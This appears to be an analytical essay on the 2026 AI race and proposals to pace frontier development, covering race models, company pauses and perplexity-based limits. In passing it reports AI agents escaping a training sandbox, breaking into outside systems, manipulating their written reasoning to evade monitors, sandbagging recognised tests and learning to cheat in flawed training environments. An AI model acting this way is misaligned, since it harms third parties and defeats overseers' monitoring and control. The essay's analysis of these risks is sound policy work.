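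Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Faster labs are more likely to win a commercial prize, but every lab's research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the prize for all of them. With illustrative numbers, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months. If only one lab slows to that pace, the others slow part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring. People who say "somebody will build it anyway" tend to overlook this benefit, but in this model one company's restraint is a poor substitute for a rule that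 binds everyone.

The second premise is hard to dispute for today's models. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol because of the company's long-running research. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of poor alignment results, so an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next.

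It is unclear whether care will be enough for much more capable systems. In 2023 Anthropic described three possibilities. Alignment might be easy, in which case what Anthropic does matters much less. It might be impossible, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI and the company's job is to prove this and raise the alarm. The argument for building is strongest in the third case, where alignment is hard but achievable with effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks "very small".

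### Why safety researchers want the strongest models

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on frontier models. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models; one is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow, because they want it to work on the next model. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to convince anyone of it.

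The incidents of 2026 support the first of these reasons. A model that can't operate a computer for hours can't break out of a test environment, so nobody could have studied that behaviour in the chatbots of 2023. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

This is a good argument for having access to strong models, but a much weaker one for being first to build them. *The Checklist*, an essay on strategy by an Anthropic researcher, calls "staying close to the frontier" perhaps the top priority for the current period, because without enough computing power or the latest methods the company would lose most of its chance to contribute. A company in second place can still be close to the frontier. METR and Apollo Research now study frontier models from inside the companies without training any. Anthropic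 trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Holding back a model like this would be harder now that the company has to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

Anthropic has not always kept this distinction clear. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints by AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, and he conceded in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

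### Models that help align their successors

Pachocki's newer reason for building stronger models is that people may need their help with alignment. Alignment depends on how a model generalises, meaning how it applies what it learned in training to new situations. No one has a satisfactory theory of this, and Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. OpenAI therefore plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment.

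Pachocki also points out that past advances in alignment were closely linked to advances in capability. For example, developers could monitor models' written reasoning only after models had learned to reason in words. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents.

One objection is that an AI model used for safety research must itself be trustworthy, since a misaligned model could undermine that research, as Anthropic has warned its investors. In 2023 Anthropic made a comparison that applies here, noting that a chess grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly ever spot a grandmaster's.

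Pachocki's own evidence strengthens the objection. OpenAI's tests suggest that the company can rely less and less on reading a model's reasoning, because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and at doing tasks without it. Enough training on very hard objectives can also teach a model with apparently good values to distort its reasoning to suit the goal.

People can still use an untrusted model for work that is easier to check than to do. If a model writes a monitor, engineers can test the monitor with planted sabotage. They can also rerun an experiment or have a weaker, better-understood model look for tricks. Such checks work less well for deciding which kinds of sabotage to plant, which may be the hardest part of the problem. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research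 "nebulous" and doubts that success is only a year or two away.

Pachocki doesn't think the plan justifies going at full speed either, and concludes in the essay that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### What rivals copied and what they cut

Amodei's favourite evidence of influence comes from recruiting. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates will praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

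The best-documented case of rivals following Anthropic is their adoption of safety frameworks, which some governments now require. Governments deserve part of the credit, because 16 companies promised them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish such frameworks, and some of the companies that followed Anthropic were also keeping that promise. Anthropic says some companies also introduced filters like its own to guard against biological weapons.

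The promise of embedded evaluators spread even faster, since Altman made it on the same day as Amodei. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge on outside evaluation. Anthropic cites that pledge alongside its own commitment.

A developer's influence over the law can also weaken it. Calvin's list includes a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. In November, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

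Competition has meanwhile weakened other practices, most visibly by shortening the time allowed for testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the later o3. People involved said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with its competitors. Some outside testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that they sometimes got days with a model where they used to get weeks.

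Companies have also changed their safety rules to account for competition. Since April 2025, OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, citing competition, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

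Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy promises delays in two situations involving highly capable models. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has that lead. If every relevant competitor can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. A close race with one careless rival meets neither condition, so the policy's appendix does not require a delay, even though a race to the bottom is most likely in that situation.

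The practices that spread were mostly ones that don't delay a release. A company that publishes a framework or admits six evaluators spends money and suffers some embarrassment, but one that tests for an extra month loses a month to its rivals. Companies do sometimes accept expensive delays, but OpenAI halted training in 2026 because its own agents had misbehaved, not because a competitor had set an example.

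### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to the bottom among *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winning team's safety level, regardless of the other teams' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

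A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and with *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, it scores 0.2. B can win by dropping its safety level to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.3. B's AI then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster, but B prefers this to losing because A's success is worth nothing to it. To stay ahead, A has to cut its safety level to 0.3. It then scores 0.5, which B could match only by taking no precautions. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

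With enmity of 0.5, A can keep its safety level at 0.6. B would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3 to win, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. If A wins, B has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3, so B has no reason to undercut A. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each settles on a safety level of µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, this is 0.5. A team that cut its level by 0.01 would be about one percentage point more likely to win. Winning is worth 0.5, so the team would gain 0.005. But the cut would also raise the risk of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases that the team already wins, a loss of 0.005. These effects cancel, so neither team gains by changing its level.

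The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 1, averaged over all possible capabilities:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Three teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 75% |

Adding a third team worsens the outcome in every row, which is awkward for a company whose founders left one frontier developer to start another. A team that knows a rival is close behind will also cut more corners on safety than one that knows nothing about its rivals' progress.

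### How well the race fits today's companies

Some of the model's assumptions are realistic. Companies do trade testing time for speed, and they know roughly how capable their rivals' public models are because they can buy access to them. But as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model also assumes that a disaster affects all firms equally, which is true of extinction but not of a lawsuit or a lost customer. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the opposite assumption, that only a team that skips safety risks a setback. Neither assumption fits the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI was careless and another company was the victim.

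The least realistic assumption is that the race has a single finishing line. Frontier developers release one model after another and share the market, so a company that has fallen behind can take the lead a month later. The precautions of the companies that are behind matter too, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into outside systems within a few months. Gan's model is better on this point because it treats every lab as adding to the danger.

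Armstrong and colleagues' model also doesn't let one team reduce how much safety slows the others, which the race to the top relies on. A company that publishes a good safety technique reduces the speed its rivals gain by skimping on safety, which has the same effect as raising µ. When no team knows any team's capability and enmity is 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. If that team's publications raise µ from 1 to 1.5, the chance falls back to 50%. The third team therefore has to make skimping about a third less rewarding for every team to offset the risk it added by joining.

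Gan's results suggest that better safety work may not be enough without a slower pace. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if labs race and devote 5% of their computing power to safety. In the model, requiring every lab to raise that share to 25% would lower the risk to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common rule on speed. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of ordinary progress in safety comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power, and a breakthrough in alignment would change them completely.

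### Weighing the gain against the acceleration

An invented example shows what the fourth premise requires. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe when it becomes powerful enough, and each additional year of preparation would cut that risk by a tenth. A company that brings the date forward by two years raises the risk to almost 25%. Its research and influence then have to cut that higher risk by 19% just to return it to its original level. Nobody knows how many years Anthropic or any other developer brings the date forward, or how much its research and influence cut the risk.

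The two effects are probably linked, because a company with enough influence to get rivals to copy its safety practices can also make them hurry. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into both races at once, which is not worthwhile if even the best available safety practices are still far from adequate.

Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy. He cites sacrifices such as supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, blocking far more biology questions than customers would like, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These sacrifices are real, and they make it harder to dismiss the argument as an excuse. But judging the strategy also requires knowing how much faster the field is moving because Anthropic is in it, and these choices don't show that.

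### An argument available to everyone

Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same reasoning, and OpenAI already does. Pachocki writes that around 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. It now directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, again as "the only way to remain at the frontier". Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and reached a similar conclusion about their own company. Each firm can cite the other as the reason it can't stop, although at most one of them can be the most careful.

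Careless companies can repeat an argument that may be true for a careful one, so outsiders should give little weight to the argument by itself and more to what would make a company stop. Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI proves impossible, but Anthropic warned in 2023 that a world where alignment is impossible might look like one where it is easy until very powerful systems exist. The evidence that should stop the company could therefore arrive too late.

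### The people who would die waiting

Some people accept that AI is risky but think the benefits justify moving fast. Amodei is sympathetic to this argument. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean more deaths from disease, and those deaths are much less speculative than an AI catastrophe.

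About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if powerful AI immediately ended all death, a year's delay would lead to at most about that many deaths. So someone who counts only people alive today should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the total risk is one in a thousand should oppose it. At Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, a delay of a year or two that greatly reduced the risk would be well justified. Counting future generations would lower the threshold, while counting poverty and illness as well as deaths would raise it.

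### Warnings as marketing

Critics accuse the companies of making their products seem powerful by calling them dangerous, and of using fear to obtain rules that protect them from competition. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) quotes an online commenter who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI want to become federally protected monopolies before they have to compete with Google, open-source developers or China. In *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Jordan Mills (2026) reports the milder criticism that the regulatory proposals are partly designed to entrench the leading companies against smaller rivals.

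AI developers certainly have a commercial incentive to call for limits on development and to publicize the risks of their models. If competitors in almost any other industry agreed to limit how fast they improved their products, regulators would suspect a cartel. A warning that a model is alarmingly good at hacking might also make a bank's security team want to buy it.

But the marketing theory explains some warnings much better than others. It doesn't explain why Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had missed severe misbehaviour, which makes the company look less competent without making Claude look any better. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, years before he had a company to promote. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, burdens Anthropic more than it would a start-up. A warning can be both good for business and true, so readers still have to check the claim itself.

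The warnings could be sincere and still exaggerated. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but in September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If models become much more capable by the autumn of 2027 and nothing close to this proves possible, the sceptics will have a stronger case. If the danger is small, speeding up the field does little harm, but the world also has less need for an especially careful company to lead it.

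### If an authoritarian state led

Amodei's remaining reason for continuing is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that controlled the most capable AI could use it to watch its citizens and overpower its neighbours. American companies can't make China stop by stopping themselves, and Amodei doesn't think they are far ahead.

This reasoning treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this model and argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too, that it sacrifices safety, and that winning may be worth less than people assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the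 United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing whether to race. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85 out of 1. If that level is its chance of avoiding a disaster worth 0, even a certain victory by racing has an expected value of only 0.85. If *W* is 0.1, losing safely is worth 0.9, which is better. If *W* is 0.5, losing safely is worth only 0.5 and racing looks much more attractive. A government that expects defeat to mean permanent domination will put *W* close to 1. Restraint also protects a country only if its rival holds back too, since the rival's AI could cause the disaster.

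Fear of an authoritarian lead is therefore a serious reason for democracies to stay ahead while they have no agreement with China, but a poor reason for Anthropic to try to beat OpenAI or Google, because the United States would keep its lead whichever company came first. A race between these companies could even help China if their discoveries leak or someone steals a model's weights.

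## Slowing capability work to let safety research catch up

A developer that believes it has to stay at the frontier can still try to slow the frontier down. By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both supported some form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast model capabilities advance without stopping development. Companies can slow down in several ways, and different work continues under each, though news reports tend to call any such step a "pause".

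| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Public access to a new model | Training, internal use and work on the model's successor |
| Delayed training run | One pretraining run | Research on training methods, further training of existing models, sales |
| Limit on internal use | Use of a new model for capability research | Safety research with the new model, capability research with older ones |
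| Shared speed limit | Training beyond a level that several companies have accepted | Everything below that level |
| Full stop | Training of more capable models, and the research behind it | Use of existing models, and safety research on them |

A delayed release keeps a model away from criminals but hardly slows the technology, because the company's own researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. By that definition, holding back a finished model isn't pacing, because the model already exists. Even a complete halt to development would leave today's models in use, with whatever dangers they have.

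### Amodei's plan

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones involved, could do catastrophic damage. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

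He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, the only step a company can take by itself. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified.

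In 2023, an open letter called for a pause. Amodei thinks a pause then would have achieved little because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models were too weak to show the behaviours that alignment researchers now study.

This argument is convincing for alignment experiments, but less so for other uses of a pause. Nobody needs a powerful model to make weights harder to steal, write a law or work out how one country could verify another's training runs, and all of that work was unfinished in late 2026. People could also keep making the argument indefinitely. In 2028, somebody could say that a pause in 2026 would have been wasted on models too weak to be informative.

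In November Amodei called for a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government block either step as well as a release. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government that power but expects the judgements to be disputed, because the science of measuring these risks is so poor. Amodei also thinks companies that comply with the law should still be open to lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause, and Mowshowitz agrees.

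The most novel part of the proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. AI already does some mundane work of this kind, such as writing code to filter training data. Amodei worries about the other extreme, in which each model builds the next and no human understands what it has done. His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is meant to distinguish the two, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

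A waiting period has an advantage over an ordinary delay, because safety researchers could use the new model while capability researchers could not. But it would be awkward to enforce. An AI agent that fixes a fault in software both groups share helps both, so somebody would have to decide which jobs count as capability research.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Anthropic adopted three measures of its own, which Amodei announced on 30 November. The first delays pretraining by at least six weeks, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would postpone the run further if necessary. The second pauses the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with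 development. The third is a 14-day trial of the waiting period for each new model that advances the frontier.

Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that none of these measures affects the models customers already have. Anthropic can keep earning money from those models, so the measures cost it much less than halting its business would.

According to Nolan, the company had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

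Outsiders can't easily tell how much the training delay slowed Anthropic down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That may be true, but embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably by comparing the training schedule before and after the decision.

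OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. It shut down its reinforcement learning service in July, then stopped training and testing its most capable models in September. In a post quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The post links that pause to an agent that had escaped from a training sandbox, a computer environment meant to isolate it, whereas news coverage at the time linked the pause to agents probing government websites.

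OpenAI's September pause stopped both training and testing, so it may well have interrupted more work than Anthropic's delay of one pretraining run. But OpenAI stopped after an accident, which left it less choice. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its decision, so its delay is better evidence that a developer will slow down before something goes wrong.

OpenAI also told Axios in November that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The delay depends on how often models fail the requirements and what happens when they do. If researchers can keep using a failed model to develop its successor, the requirements will delay public access far more than they delay the technology's development.

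### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's computer model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. In those six weeks, its researchers can still test new methods on smaller models, improve existing ones and prepare a better run for January. They mainly lose the help the new model would have given them during the delay. Suppose that model would make research 6% faster. Over 42 days without it, they would lose 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but this arithmetic shows how a long delay to one run can slow research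 only slightly.

Waiting periods slow research more because they apply to every new model. If a model doubled the pace of research, waiting two weeks to use it would lose a week of progress at the new pace. The loss from each wait grows as AI does more of the research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
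| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, the group generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's experiment covers only new models that advance the frontier, so a company that improved its models in many small steps could avoid most of the delay.

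Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because a six-week delay is a serious setback for one company in a close race but only slightly slows the whole field's progress towards dangerous AI.

Neither figure measures how much safer the next model will be. If Anthropic's security staff need until January to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay lets them finish before the new weights exist. That could be very valuable even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days.

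### The case for an early pause

The AI Futures Project wants much more than waiting periods. It thinks that making the risk from superintelligence very small will take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. The United States could therefore get those years only through an international agreement.

The group would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to to avoid losing. Meanwhile, the United States would look for ways to slow China down.

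If alignment needs many years, it also needs an international agreement, since no country has a lead that long to use up. That it needs many years is a forecast, and Amodei is more hopeful about what an extra year or two could do. But cutting the risk from 20% to 10% would be a great improvement and still leave an enormous risk. Amodei and the AI Futures Project could agree about what two years would achieve and disagree about whether that would be enough.

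Pausing before the talks begin is harder to justify. China's government might treat the pause as a chance to catch up, and American negotiators would have less to offer as the lead shrank. The plan limits that danger by letting companies resume before they lose their lead, though they would have to recognise in time that they were about to lose it. By November the White House had taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline is a much smaller measure than a joint slowdown.

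Because research continues while a training run is delayed, the group would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development than block particular models until their developers have shown that they are safe. A regulator can count chips without settling whether a model is aligned. But a cap is cruder, since it would also restrict safety research unless the rules exempted it, and an exemption would give companies a reason to label capability work as safety research.

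The AI Futures Project concedes that it may be good to start with domestic rules for pacing American companies, although its earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. American rules would slow only one country at first, but they would also test the methods an international agreement would need.

### A speed limit measured in perplexity

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. As Constantin notes, they didn't say where to set the first limit,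 who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They suggest perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Pachocki (2026) had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To find the model's log-perplexity, testers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, average these logarithms and drop the minus sign. A lower log-perplexity means better prediction.

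Suppose an older model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. The logarithms are −0.22, −0.69 and −1.61, so its log-perplexity is 0.84. A newer model assigns the same tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, so its log-perplexity is 0.67. Under a shared limit of 0.70, companies could train the older model but not the newer one.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Pachocki, transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear once loss fell below 0.8. He expects more to appear between roughly 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 gave it about 40%, and a model in the new range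 would give it about 50%.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central part of Pachocki's proposal, under which developers would commit not to cross a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Unlike a six-week delay, this kind of delay ends only when the safety work is done.

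### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss reflects only the first stage of training, so it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked the weaker GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

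In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their ability rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would probably also put more effort into everything it left out. Even so, a rule that made one year's progress take nearly two would slow AI far more than a single delayed training run.

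Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to manipulate. A company could stay within the limit by changing its training in a way that raised the loss without weakening the model.

Even honest companies can report figures that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, so that the negative log probabilities of its tokens add up to 9 for each model. A company that splits the sentence into 10 tokens reports an average of 0.90 per token, and one that splits it into 12 reports 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this if the companies also used the same test text, but a company could still deliberately make its figure worse.

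Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company believes flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, then cross the next limit soon after it was lifted.

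These are good objections to a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's additions fit that wording. He wants companies to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measures reflect the danger more directly, though a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it. Keeping perplexity among the measures would help with that problem, since a raw model would probably find it harder to hide how well it predicts text.

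The objection that companies could manipulate their results is more serious, because it would apply to almost any measurement that could stop a company from training a model. To address this, companies would need to let outsiders inspect how they produced their results.

### Why companies rarely slow down alone

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) mentions an obvious objection to the employees' July statement, that companies were asking the US government to stop work they could stop themselves. Executives usually answer by pointing to their rivals, the law, their shareholders or China.

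The promises to delay in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depend on how far ahead the company is or how careful its competitors are. The promise based on its lead lasts only while that lead is clear, so if Anthropic were two months ahead, it would be committed to delaying for about two months, however dangerous its model was.

Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this reasoning with numbers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, but 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67% when it races. If it stops, the chance is 60%, because a rival would build superintelligence instead.

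These numbers are a reason not to stop for good, but they don't show whether to slow down. Suppose a few months' delay lowers Anthropic's chance of finishing first from one in three to one in four. The delay is worthwhile if the extra care raises Anthropic's own chance of success from 80% to more than about 87%. A smaller improvement would be enough if rivals also slowed down a little or copied its precautions. The competitor clauses are based on a fear of falling behind, but Amodei himself says a company can influence others without being in the lead.

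Competition law is a better reason to ask the government for help than to continue capability work at full speed. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could well qualify, perhaps even if the companies meant well. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei is therefore right that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". But the law doesn't stop a company from deciding by itself to delay a model, as Anthropic did. Congress can also permit joint action, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out certain government-approved agreements.

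Shareholders are a weak excuse for not slowing down at Anthropic, because they can't outvote the founders. The company's computing commitments limit it more, since a long slowdown could leave it unable to pay for them. That doesn't show that slowing down would be wrong, but it is a reason to avoid commitments the company can afford only if it never slows down.

Competition with China is the most serious of the four reasons, but it justifies less than executives often suggest. A six-week delay by all the American companies would use up an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead, so they couldn't repeat it many times. If only Anthropic delayed, the country would lose less of its lead, since another American company could stay ahead. Time spent securing weights may even protect that lead from theft.

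Governments can also try to lengthen America's lead over China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills intended to restrain China and argues that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If he is right, fear of China limits how long American companies can slow down by themselves, but it is no reason to refuse a delay within that limit, or a longer one that China also accepts.

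### What the time would have to buy

A delay alone doesn't make a model safer. If capability teams use the freed chips to improve existing models, safety researchers get done only what they would have done in those weeks anyway, while the models they have to secure get stronger.

Anthropic's staff transfers may therefore matter more than its delay. A hundred people working for six weeks contribute 11 or 12 person-years. If they stay on safety work for a year, they contribute 100 person-years, and the capability teams lose as much. People who have spent years on pretraining will need time to become useful alignment researchers, but many could start on security and monitoring straight away.

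The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers should first have these people find and repair the training environments that teach models to cheat, and build monitors that still work when a model's written reasoning is misleading. Developers also need to build test environments that agents can't escape and secure model weights against theft by hostile states. Governments would have to use the same months to develop ways to verify training runs in other countries, because a longer slowdown would otherwise depend on trust.

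Some of this work has a clear finishing point because the results can be tested. A company can hire skilled attackers to try to steal the weights, or plant sabotage to see whether its monitors catch it. Alignment is much harder to test, and a company under pressure to resume will be tempted to call any improvement sufficient. When Amodei announced the delay, he referred to "a higher standard of alignment and security" but didn't say how Anthropic would measure it. The company could publish the tests that its next model and its security have to pass before January's run begins, and let its embedded evaluators report the results.
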